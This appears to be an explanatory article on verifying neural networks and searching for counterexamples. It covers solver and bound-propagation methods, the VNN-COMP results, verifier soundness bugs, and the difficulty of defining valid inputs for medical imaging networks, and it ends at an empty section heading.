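# Verifying neural networks and searching for counterexamples when no generator defines the valid inputs

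## How is a neural network verified, and where do the valid inputs enter?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing a network on ten thousand images only shows how it behaves on those images. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, can cover an infinite set of inputs at once, including images that nobody has looked at. Counterexample search, or falsification, looks for a single input in the set on which the network misbehaves. Finding one proves that the network violates the requirement, but finding none doesn't prove that the network meets it, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

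Verification and counterexample search both run over a *specified set* of inputs, which somebody must define mathematically before any program can run. This is easy when a simulator produces all the inputs a network will ever receive. The simulator is then an *explicit generator*, and whatever it can produce is valid by definition. No such generator exists for a network that reads chest radiographs or CT scans of the kidney. A *valid input* is then one that a user could properly give the network in its intended use, such as a real scan of the right organ from a supported scanner. The specified set can differ considerably from the set of valid inputs, and neither a proof nor a search that finds no counterexample will reveal the difference.

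### Preconditions and postconditions

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list f(x), such as a score for each possible diagnosis. A property of the network has the form "if x meets the precondition, then f(x) meets the postcondition", and the specified set is every x that meets the precondition. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes this as h(x) > 0 for every x in a region C, where h reduces the network's output to one number that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable.

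Researchers most often check local robustness. Here C contains every image that differs from one reference image by at most ε in each pixel, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h(x) is positive for every image in C, changing each pixel of the reference image by at most ε cannot change its classification.

A network with two pixels is enough to show how the methods work:

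f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. Here f measures the contrast between the two pixels. Suppose both pixels equal 0.45 in a reference image and each can move by up to 0.05. The precondition is then the square [0.4, 0.5] by [0.4, 0.5], and the postcondition is that f(x) is at most 0.15. A person can see that this holds because two numbers between 0.4 and 0.5 never differ by more than 0.1, but a program needs a way to prove it that also works for millions of neurons.

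A verifier returns "unsat" if it has proved the property, "sat" if it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" if it has done neither. The first two names look backwards because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the description of a counterexample. If no input can satisfy it, the property holds. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false on the specified set. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "sat" or "unsat". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

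*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes tools that combine these qualities differently. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, describe it as sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is mainly a search tool. It samples the specified set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and returns "unsat" if these stay within limits. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". They can be wrong because the true extreme may lie between the samples.

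### How a program reaches a proof

One family of methods uses a general-purpose solver to answer the whole verification question. ReLUs complicate this because each one has two cases. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network computes only weighted sums, which solvers handle easily. The encoding therefore gives each neuron an on/off variable, and the solver searches for an input and a setting of these variables that violate the property.

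A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does this by logical elimination. For the two-pixel network, it might start by assuming that the first neuron is on. Then x₁ is larger than x₂, the second neuron is off and f(x) = x₁ − x₂. A violation would need a difference above 0.15, but the difference is at most 0.1 within the square, so the assumption leads to a contradiction. The solver records the contradiction to avoid trying the same combination again, then assumes that the first neuron is off, which fails in the same way. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, works this way. It combines "conflict-driven clause learning", the technical name for recording contradictions, with a routine that checks whether a partial assignment of on and off states to the neurons is still feasible.

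A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver treats the same question as optimisation. Write z for the number that enters a ReLU, y for the number that leaves it and a for a switch that can only be 0 or 1. On the square, z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.1a, y ≤ z + 0.1(1 − a)

With a = 1 they force y to equal z, and with a = 0 they force y to be zero. The solver maximises the sum of the two outputs over the whole square and all settings of the two switches. The maximum is 0.1, and the property holds.

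The number of cases limits both approaches. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ settings, so even a small network of 300 neurons can have more than 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out large blocks of these at a time, but no known method does this quickly on every network. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the problem as "NP-complete and slow". NP-complete problems are a class for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases.

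Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. Its simplest version, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.1. The same holds for the second, so the sum lies between 0 and 0.2. The upper bound exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the proof fails. Since no counterexample has been found either, the correct verdict at this stage is "unknown". In fact, no counterexample exists, because the two neurons can never both return 0.1. Whenever one is positive, the other is zero. Interval arithmetic does not capture this because it bounds each neuron separately.

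Linear bound propagation keeps more of the connection. It bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of a range, one above and one below, though this example needs only the line above. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.05. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.05 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.05. The pixels cancel, leaving a bound of 0.1, which proves the toy property at once. In larger networks, the gaps between the ReLUs and their lines build up from layer to layer, and the final bound is often too loose to show whether the property holds. α,β-CROWN, a verifier led from the University of Illinois, uses such lines and adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Other tools enclose the outputs in other shapes, such as zonotopes (a kind of many-sided box) or star sets (a base point plus weighted directions of change). Each enclosure contains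 every output the network can produce on the specified set, and usually some it cannot. If the whole enclosure meets the postcondition, so does the network, but if it does not, the result is inconclusive.

Branch and bound tightens a loose bound by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one separately. In the example, the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ is larger, the first neuron is on, the second is off, and f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.1. Where x₂ is larger, the neurons swap roles and f(x) = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.1. The two pieces cover the square and both bounds are below 0.15, so even plain interval arithmetic now yields a proof.

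A verifier can also cut the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the square at x₁ = 0.45 lowers the interval bound to exactly 0.15 on each half, which is just enough, and quartering it lowers the bound to 0.1. This works well for a network with a handful of inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, far too many directions to cut along, so for larger ReLU networks tools tend to cut on neurons. The tool cuts any undecided piece again until every piece has a proof, one yields a counterexample, or time runs out. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off settings, and each fully fixed setting is an easy linear problem, so without a time limit the procedure must end. This makes it complete, although it can take a very long time.

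These families have largely merged in practice. α,β-CROWN switches to MIP for smaller networks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations to look for a quick counterexample, then tries coarse enclosures, then finer ones, and finally an exact analysis. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation inside branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

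### What the tools can do, and how far to trust them

Neural network verifiers compete in VNN-COMP, an annual contest founded in 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025 eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers ran the tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples on the regular track.

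It won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams, thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks. The tool vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program, came ninth. It tries an off-the-shelf attack, then linear bounds without branching, and otherwise answers "unknown". It entered every benchmark, which helps when scores are added up, but its rank still suggests that a fair share of the instances no longer needs sophisticated methods.

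The reported network sizes can mislead. One benchmark uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its instances only one pixel can vary. The benchmark for vision transformers, a more recent kind of image network, had to use models with two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and roughly 60% accuracy. It limits changes to 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

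A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. Contest organisers have traditionally caught these errors by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. This check misses the error if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

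Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such cases. They trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, towards two conflicting goals. Each network had to misclassify ten inputs that the researchers had planted near the edges of the permitted regions, and it had to classify correctly everything that an attack could find around them. They then ran much stronger attacks, one of which made 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and threw out every planted input that these exposed or that the network did not in fact misclassify. Of 260 planted inputs, 206 survived as hidden counterexamples. (Strong attacks therefore came back empty-handed from 206 regions that did contain a violation. The researchers designed the regions for that purpose, so the figure says little about ordinary networks, but it does show how weak a failed search can be as evidence.)

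Any verifier that "proves" one of these 206 properties has a bug, and three verifiers did so. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in the mode that splits on neurons, each reported ten false proofs, all on networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small windows of an image by their averages. The cause was a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds without warning when the window did not move by exactly its own width at each step. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on a network with a different activation function and on both vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the fault lay in its link to an external optimisation program but had not found the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false results, though neither could run on the transformers.

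The auto_LiRPA case is more instructive because two verifiers from different universities produced the same false proofs. Agreement between tools is poor evidence when they compute their bounds with the same code. Several of the people behind SoundnessBench also work on α,β-CROWN. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

Rounding can also affect the result, because verifiers usually treat the network as computing with real numbers, while it runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth, and the number of wrong or unsupported answers changed greatly. NeuralSAT went from 5 to 17, CORA from 2 to 20 and SobolBox from 55 to 437, while α,β-CROWN had none either way.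 Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, which requires a counterexample to lie exactly inside the specified input set, because any tolerance there would enlarge the set and could turn a true property into a false one. A counterexample whose output narrowly fails to violate the property still earns points, but it can no longer invalidate another tool's proof.

In the longer term, the organisers aim to make every tool output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. That would deal with most of the errors above, but it would not help when a precondition describes the wrong inputs.

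### Who supplies the precondition

Users pass their properties to a verifier in VNN-LIB, a standard file format. In its first version, the two-pixel question looks roughly like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X1) (<= X1 0.5)))
(assert (> Y0 0.15))
```

X0 and X1 stand for the two pixels and Y0 for the output. The first two lines are the precondition, and the third is the violation that the tool should look for. The user supplies all three. If the user writes 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the first two lines, the specified set includes the image (0.5, 0.3), which has a contrast of 0.2, and the verifier correctly returns it as a counterexample. The verdict is now the opposite, although the network and the limit are unchanged. Neither the file nor the network shows whether the two-pixel camera could ever take this image. If it could not, the result is a *spurious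 counterexample*, an invalid input that violates the property.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults in the first version of the VNN-LIB format: it had no formal grammar, so tools read the same file differently; it allowed only one network with one input and one output; and users could not state whether they meant real or floating-point numbers. Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), fixes all three and gives every query an exact mathematical meaning. A query is still a formula made of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or" over a network's inputs and outputs, so a proof can be restricted to the valid inputs only if such a formula can describe them.

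For many of the contest's benchmarks they fit well enough, as a sample from Kaulen and colleagues shows.

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Specified set |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | Ranges for five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | The entire bounded state space, two to six numbers |
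| ViT | Classification of small photographs | Every image within 1/255 per pixel of a test image |
| MetaRoom | Recognition of indoor objects | The range each pixel covers while a simulated camera moves by a tiny amount |
| cGAN | Generation of road images and estimation of distance | Ranges for the one distance and four noise values that control an image generator |
| safeNLP | Classification of sentences put to chatbots | The smallest box around the numerical codes of a sentence's rewordings |

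The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities with known limits, and an engineer can write down the situations that matter. In cersyve the specified set is the whole state space, so a proof covers every state. MetaRoom has an explicit generator, a procedure that projects a dense three-dimensional scan of a room into the camera, but the benchmark gives each pixel its own range, and the resulting box contains many combinations of pixel values that no camera movement would produce. The vision-transformer benchmark describes only small neighbourhoods of existing photographs.

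None of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses medical images. The closest is safeNLP, part of which covers medical questions typed to a chatbot. The 2026 list of applications has no medical imaging either. This may be partly because of who takes part, but valid medical images are also hard to define. A chest radiograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of about a million numbers. Requiring each number to lie between black and white gives a set that contains every possible radiograph of that size, along with random static, unrelated photographs and radiographs of the wrong body part. Nobody has a formula in pixel values for the smaller set of images that real machines record of real patients' chests, which depends on anatomy, disease, posture, implants, exposure and the scanner's software.

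The postcondition has the same problem. In ACAS Xu, a rule can say which advice is acceptable in a given state of the aircraft. For an arbitrary radiograph, no rule computes the right diagnosis from the pixels, which is why a network is needed. Local robustness avoids this problem by using the label that a radiologist gave to the reference image, but that label applies only to images close enough to show the same thing. A radiologist can tell at a glance whether a film is a usable chest radiograph, but cannot express that judgement as a list of inequalities for a verifier.

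## What do a proof and a counterexample show when the valid inputs are only approximated?

When the set of valid inputs V can't be defined exactly, verification and counterexample search have to use a specified set S that only approximates it. A proof covers every input in S, so it covers every valid input only if S contains all of V. A counterexample found in S is a real failure only if it also lies in V. S should therefore err toward including invalid inputs for verification and toward excluding valid inputs for counterexample search.

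| How S relates to V | If a verifier proves the property on S | If a search finds a violation in S |
|---|---|---|
| S contains V and more | The property holds for every valid input | The violation may be spurious |
| S lies inside V | The property may still fail on valid inputs outside S | The violation is real |
| S and V overlap only partly | The property may still fail on valid inputs outside S | The violation may be spurious |

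A small box around one patient's radiograph belongs in the last row because it includes patterns of pixel noise that no scanner would record and leaves out nearly all other patients' radiographs.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe testing and verification in terms of bounds. Testing that finds n failures shows that there are at least n, but an engineer wants an upper bound. If S only approximates V, both bounds are weaker. Only violations in V count towards the lower bound. For the upper bound, suppose a verifier proves the property on S, and S contains 95% of the scans that a hospital will submit. The network can then violate the property on at most 5% of the submitted scans, but those could include every scan of some rare condition.

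One valid scan outside S shows that S does not contain V. If every scan checked falls inside S, that is evidence that few valid scans lie outside it, but it doesn't prove that S contains V, however many scans are checked. If more than 1% of the hospital's scans lay outside S, 300 randomly chosen scans would all fall inside it less than 5% of the time.

### From two pixels to the pixel cube

The two-pixel network from the previous section computes the contrast between its pixels, which must not exceed 0.15. Suppose the camera's lens blurs every picture so much that the two pixels never differ by more than 0.1. V is then the set of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. The network meets the requirement on all of V because the contrast there never exceeds 0.1.

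A user who doesn't know about the blur might run the verifier on the whole unit square, where each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier would correctly return a counterexample such as (1, 0), which has a contrast of 1. Violations fill about 72% of the square, but none of them is a valid image.

The smaller square used earlier, [0.4, 0.5] by [0.4, 0.5], has the opposite fault. All of it is valid, but it makes up only about 5% of V. The proof on that square does not cover valid images such as (0.9, 0.85). The network handles this image correctly, but another network with the same proof might not. For example, adding a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 0.7), changes nothing on the small square, because the neuron is always off there. At (0.9, 0.85), however, it raises the output from 0.05 to 0.25, which violates the limit.

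In this case the user can write V down by adding the conditions x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.1 to the precondition for the unit square. The linear bounds from the earlier proof still apply and again give a maximum of 0.1. With more pixels, V quickly becomes a tiny part of the space around it. If each pixel in a row of ten must be within 0.1 of its neighbour, fewer than one in 1.9 million random rows is valid.

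For a real image, the equivalent of the unit square is a cube with one dimension per pixel, each running from black to white. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network from the carmaker Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point a car should steer towards. According to a footnote, verification over the full pixel cube "always" produces counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and experts reject them. The footnote gives no counts, but the claim fits the arithmetic above. The verifier's answer of "sat" is correct for the cube, but the user still does not know whether any valid image violates the property. Excluding the rejected image from S hardly helps when violations fill whole regions.

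It is debatable whether a violation outside V is a fault. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that many ordinary programs, such as compilers, have undefined behaviour for some inputs. They also argue that security requires guarantees for unusual inputs that an attacker has crafted. If an attacker can send arbitrary files to a diagnostic network, its developers need to consider more than the scans honest users would submit.

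### What a model of the valid inputs needs

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with programs that run in a particular environment, and they use "environment models" to describe the inputs that can occur. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues name three requirements for such a model.

The kind of accuracy that a model of the feasible inputs needs depends on its use. In a search for failures, the model must contain only feasible inputs, even if it misses some, because otherwise the counterexamples may be infeasible. A proof requires a model that contains all feasible inputs, even if it also contains infeasible ones.

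The model must also be generative, meaning that a program can use it to produce inputs. An out-of-distribution detector usually does not meet this requirement, because it only judges whether a given input resembles the training data.

Finally, verification needs a model that translates into something a verifier can process, such as a logical formula, a box or a zonotope.

Toledo and colleagues consider it intractable in general to write an accurate model by hand for networks that process camera images, so they train a generative model instead. A learned model can both miss rare inputs and produce impossible ones.

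One way to respect the accuracy requirement is to use two sets, a small one that lies safely inside V and a large one that safely contains V. A counterexample in the small set is real, and a proof on the large set covers every valid input. If the only violation found is in the large set but outside the small one, someone has to judge whether it is a valid image.

Another way is to use a set that may be too small and refuse every input outside it. Cheng and colleagues build their set from the network's responses to its training data, and they acknowledge that it may not cover everything the car will meet. They therefore require a *runtime monitor*, which checks each incoming image and raises a warning if the image falls outside the set. The proof then applies to every image that passes the monitor. However, the monitor will also flag some valid images, and the system needs another way to handle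 those.

### Three meanings of "valid"

So far we have treated V as a given set, but people use "valid" in at least three senses. It can mean that a scanner could produce the image, that the image falls within the network's intended use, or that experts agree on the right answer. Our example is an imaginary network for detecting collapsed lungs on frontal chest radiographs of adults.

| Image | Could a scanner produce it? | Is it within the intended use? | Would experts agree on the answer? |
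|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal film of an adult with a large collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontal film with a faint line that could be the edge of a lung or a fold of skin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Side view of an adult's chest with a large collapsed lung | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first film after somebody has painted its background in flat grey | No | No | Yes |

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, count an input as valid if a person can confidently assign it a label. They separate this from realism, since a digitally altered picture of a dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Their definition suits tests of everyday image classifiers, but for the imaginary network it would admit the painted film and exclude the faint line, even though patients do have films with faint lines and doctors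 will submit them. Defining V as everything a scanner can produce would be too broad, since that includes images of wrists. For a medical network, V should therefore be defined by the intended use.

Whether an image falls within the intended use can depend on facts the image doesn't show. An X-ray of a seventeen-year-old may look exactly like one of an eighteen-year-old, though only the second patient is an adult. A set specified only by pixel values must include both X-rays or neither.

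A fourth idea, resemblance to the training data, is easy to confuse with validity. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) sort the images that a diagnostic network should reject into three groups. The first group is unrelated to the task, such as a wrist film given to a chest network. The second was incorrectly prepared, such as a blurred film or a side view. The third was missing from the training data because of how the developers selected it, such as films of an unseen disease. Rejecting films of an unseen disease may be prudent, but a patient with that disease can still fall within the intended use. In that case, a set built from the training data would leave out part of V.

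If V includes only images with an agreed answer, disagreement between radiologists makes its boundary even less clear. Suppose each radiologist has a 90% chance of seeing a collapsed lung on a certain film, independently of the others. Three radiologists will be unanimous 73% of the time, and five only 59% of the time, so whether the film belongs to V depends on how many people look at it and on chance. Leaving disputed films out would remove many of the cases where a doctor most wants help. If they stay in, the postcondition must not demand a single diagnosis, because nobody could check whether the network had violated it. It could accept either answer, or require the network to refer the film to a doctor.

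People disagree even on much simpler images. Riccio and Tonella had pairs of crowd workers judge whether images were valid, using images that five test generators had produced to mislead classifiers. For handwritten digits, the two workers agreed in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the generator. For photographs of house numbers, which are blurrier and often show neighbouring digits, they agreed in only 68 to 76% of cases.

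The same experiment shows that a counterexample can be a false alarm even if the image is valid. The generators alter an image with a known label, on the assumption that the label still applies afterwards. On average, only 38% of the house-number images that people accepted as valid still showed the original digit. One had changed from a 5 to a recognisable 1, so the network was right not to classify it as a 5.

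*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports how many apparent failures human assessors accepted as valid for several newer generators. In one test, a search with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, produced 87 apparent misclassifications of handwritten digits. Assessors agreed that 35 of these showed a digit, and only 12 still showed the intended digit. Results varied widely with the subject. For pictures of pizza, the same kind of model produced 73 apparent failures, and people recognised a real object in all of them and a pizza in 63.

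A proof can also be misleading if the correct label changes within S. If S contains images that people read as a 1, a proof that the network labels everything in S as a 5 shows that the network mislabels those images.

### Letting people decide

People can also judge whether each input is valid without defining V in terms of pixels. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that relies on such judgements. Defenders would submit programs that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. Attackers would have full access to each program and could submit any picture, rather than only small alterations of existing photographs.

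A submitted picture would count only if at least three people examined it and all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image. Judges who answered "definitely" had to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The attacker won if a program confidently gave the wrong answer to a picture that passed. Programs could abstain on any attack, but they had to classify 80% of an ordinary test set correctly. The first program to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

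These rules avoid disputes about the boundary of V by counting only images well inside it. People can decide whether a given image belongs to V, which is enough to check a counterexample found by a search, but they can't judge every image in S for a verifier. Even the contest had to limit each team to ten attacks a day because of the human work involved.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. An ordinary image classifier got all of the clean images right but only 1.6% and 4% under the two attacks that alter pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against every attack, according to the copy of the project's page on the software directory Ecosyste.ms. For all these scores, the network could decline to classify a fifth of the images. The scores are also weak evidence of how a network would perform against attacks outside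 the warm-up. Brown and colleagues had themselves shown that a few lines of code can defeat both pixel attacks without making the network any more reliable, by adding random noise to the image and rounding the network's answer to zero or one.

In April 2020 the organisers were checking the winning submission and preparing to launch the full contest, which appears never to have started. The code was last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's directory entry *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, still lists that date. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a separate contest on unrestricted attacks, which used 15,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

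### Is describing the valid inputs as hard as the task itself?

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) doubt that anyone can write a proper specification by hand. They consider it "no easier than directly programming a solution to the machine learning problem itself". If they are right, a user who could describe V would not need the network. They propose instead to define sets of inputs by the activity of the network's own neurons.

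The objection is correct for a complete specification. If somebody had a formula for the valid images of each possible diagnosis, a program could diagnose a new film by checking which formula the film satisfies. Writing the specification must therefore be at least as hard as writing a perfect diagnostic program.

A precondition requires less, because it only has to separate valid images from invalid ones. Deciding that a film shows a wrist does not involve diagnosing a chest. Cao and colleagues trained detectors for chest networks and tested them on unrelated images, on wrongly prepared ones such as side views, and on frontal films of four conditions left out of training. Many detectors handled the unrelated and wrongly prepared images adequately, but none did significantly better than guessing on the unseen conditions. (*DIAGNOSE*, 2022, notes that badly acquired images are harder to filter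 out than unrelated ones, since they share some content with good images.) The objection is therefore much weaker if V depends on body part and view than if V depends on the disease. It applies fully if V contains only films on which experts agree, because predicting whether they will agree requires reading the film.

A neural network that detects valid images could serve as the precondition, with S as the set of all images it accepts, but S could differ from the set of valid images. Cao and colleagues measured how often their detectors were right on samples of real images, whereas a verifier would consider every image the detector could accept, including strange ones it accepts by mistake. S would also lack any valid image that the detector wrongly rejects.

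However, neither a proof nor a search requires an exact V. In the two-pixel example, the user could overestimate the largest difference between valid pixels as 0.15 instead of 0.1, and the proof would still succeed. The postcondition also doesn't always have to contain the right answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example that a network should never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Writing this condition doesn't require a full account of how to drive, but somebody still has to define which images show such a road.

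For a proof to cover every valid input, S must contain V, be simple enough for a verifier to process, and contain no violation of the property. Whether such a set exists depends partly on how the network behaves just outside V, where its developers may never have trained or tested it. If the network violates the property immediately outside V, even an S slightly larger than V will contain a violation.

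## How much can be learned by verifying around images already in hand?

Researchers usually check local robustness around a labelled image so that they don't have to describe all valid inputs. The specified set is then a *norm ball*, which contains every image within a fixed distance, the radius ε, of the labelled one. The norm is the rule for measuring distance.

Two norms are common. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. For a reference image x, the two balls are

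B∞(x, ε) = all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

B₂(x, ε) = all images x′ with √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε

Changing the two-pixel image (0.45, 0.45) to (0.48, 0.41) changes the pixel values by 0.03 and 0.04, so the L∞ distance is 0.04 and the L2 distance is 0.05. With a radius of 0.04, the new image is in the L∞ ball around the original but not in the L2 ball.

L2 and L∞ balls differ more as the number of pixels grows. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an L2 ball of radius 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or all 784 to change by about 0.036 each. An L∞ ball of radius 0.036 allows the second change but not the first. Verification research mostly uses L∞ balls, which give each pixel its own range and require less computation.

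Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, a guide to the NNV verifier, shows how to verify a network around a CT or MRI slice with a radius of 0.02. The program first checks that the network classifies the original slice correctly. It then tests two extreme images, one with every pixel darkened by 0.02 and one with every pixel brightened by the same amount. If either changes the network's answer, the program has found a counterexample and can skip the slow proof. Otherwise it tries to prove that the answer stays the same for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.02.

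### Results on small medical images

The standard test set in this field is MNIST, which contains grey 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. MedMNIST contains medical images shrunk to a similar size. Few researchers have reported how often proofs succeed for diagnoses on these images. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam did so in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, a student paper from Vanderbilt, using PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays with or without pneumonia) and DermaMNIST (seven classes of skin image). They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a small network with two convolutional layers. For each setting, they picked 20 correctly classified images and ran both Marabou, with a limit of 120 seconds, and α,β-CROWN on each image, for a total of 40 runs.

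| Task and network | Proofs at the smaller radius | Proofs at the larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, fully connected | 40 of 40 (1/255) | 34 of 40 (3/255) |
| Pneumonia, convolutional | 40 of 40 (1/255) | 38 of 40 (3/255) |
| Skin, fully connected | 38 of 40 (3/255) | 34 of 40 (5/255) |
| Skin, convolutional | 20 of 40 (3/255) | 4 of 40 (5/255) |

A radius of 5/255 is five grey levels. The counts are approximate because the paper's totals disagree (416 proofs across all its experiments by one count, 406 by another). They also exclude images the networks already misclassified, about one in six chest films and three in ten skin images. A sample of 20 images is also very small. If proofs were possible for only 86% of correctly classified chest films, such a sample would still yield 20 proofs about one time in twenty.

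Proofs at larger radii usually require a network trained with proofs in mind. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) used the same two image sets at a radius of 0.025, or about six grey levels. It examined a different property, that the network's explanation (the parts of the image its answer depends on) stays roughly the same. Only the specially trained networks gave useful bounds. The ordinary pneumonia network resisted attacks well, but the researchers could not prove anything about it.

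MNIST results show a similar gap for labels. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports on four networks trained for provable robustness. At a radius of 0.2, its verifier proved robustness for 62% to 88% of 300 test images, depending on the network. The networks misclassified most of the other images, either unaltered or under attack.

For ordinary networks the provable radii are much smaller, and the results depend heavily on chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All were about 99.5% accurate. At a radius of 0.007, less than two grey levels, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 54% of 100 images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 percentage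 points. A result for one network is therefore a poor guide to the result for another trained by the same recipe.

A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao tested whether that ranking would hold on other images by splitting their images into two halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so the best network on one set of images may be only average on another.

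### New scans lie outside the balls

A proof around a stored radiograph does not directly apply to the next patient's radiograph. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. If a rib lies slightly higher in the new film, some pixels change from lung to bone, and the distance can easily exceed every radius in the table above.

Geng and colleagues found that even the two most similar MNIST images of the same digit were further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest. One test image of a 1 was 0.53 from the nearest training image, but that training image had a counterexample only 0.2 away. No verifier could therefore have proved the network robust in a ball around the training image large enough to include the test image.

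Better training cannot solve this either. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0.5, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. Balls of radius 0.53 around a training image of a 1 and a training image of a 7 would therefore both contain the grey image. No network can label it both 1 and 7, so every network must violate at least one of the two properties.

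If the test images are a random sample from the same population as future patients' scans, the share of them with a proof estimates how often the network will be both correct and stable around a new scan.

A hospital could also run the verifier on each new scan as it arrives. Nobody has labelled that scan yet, so a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a network that classified every scan as healthy would pass at any radius.

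### The balls contain noise that no scanner makes

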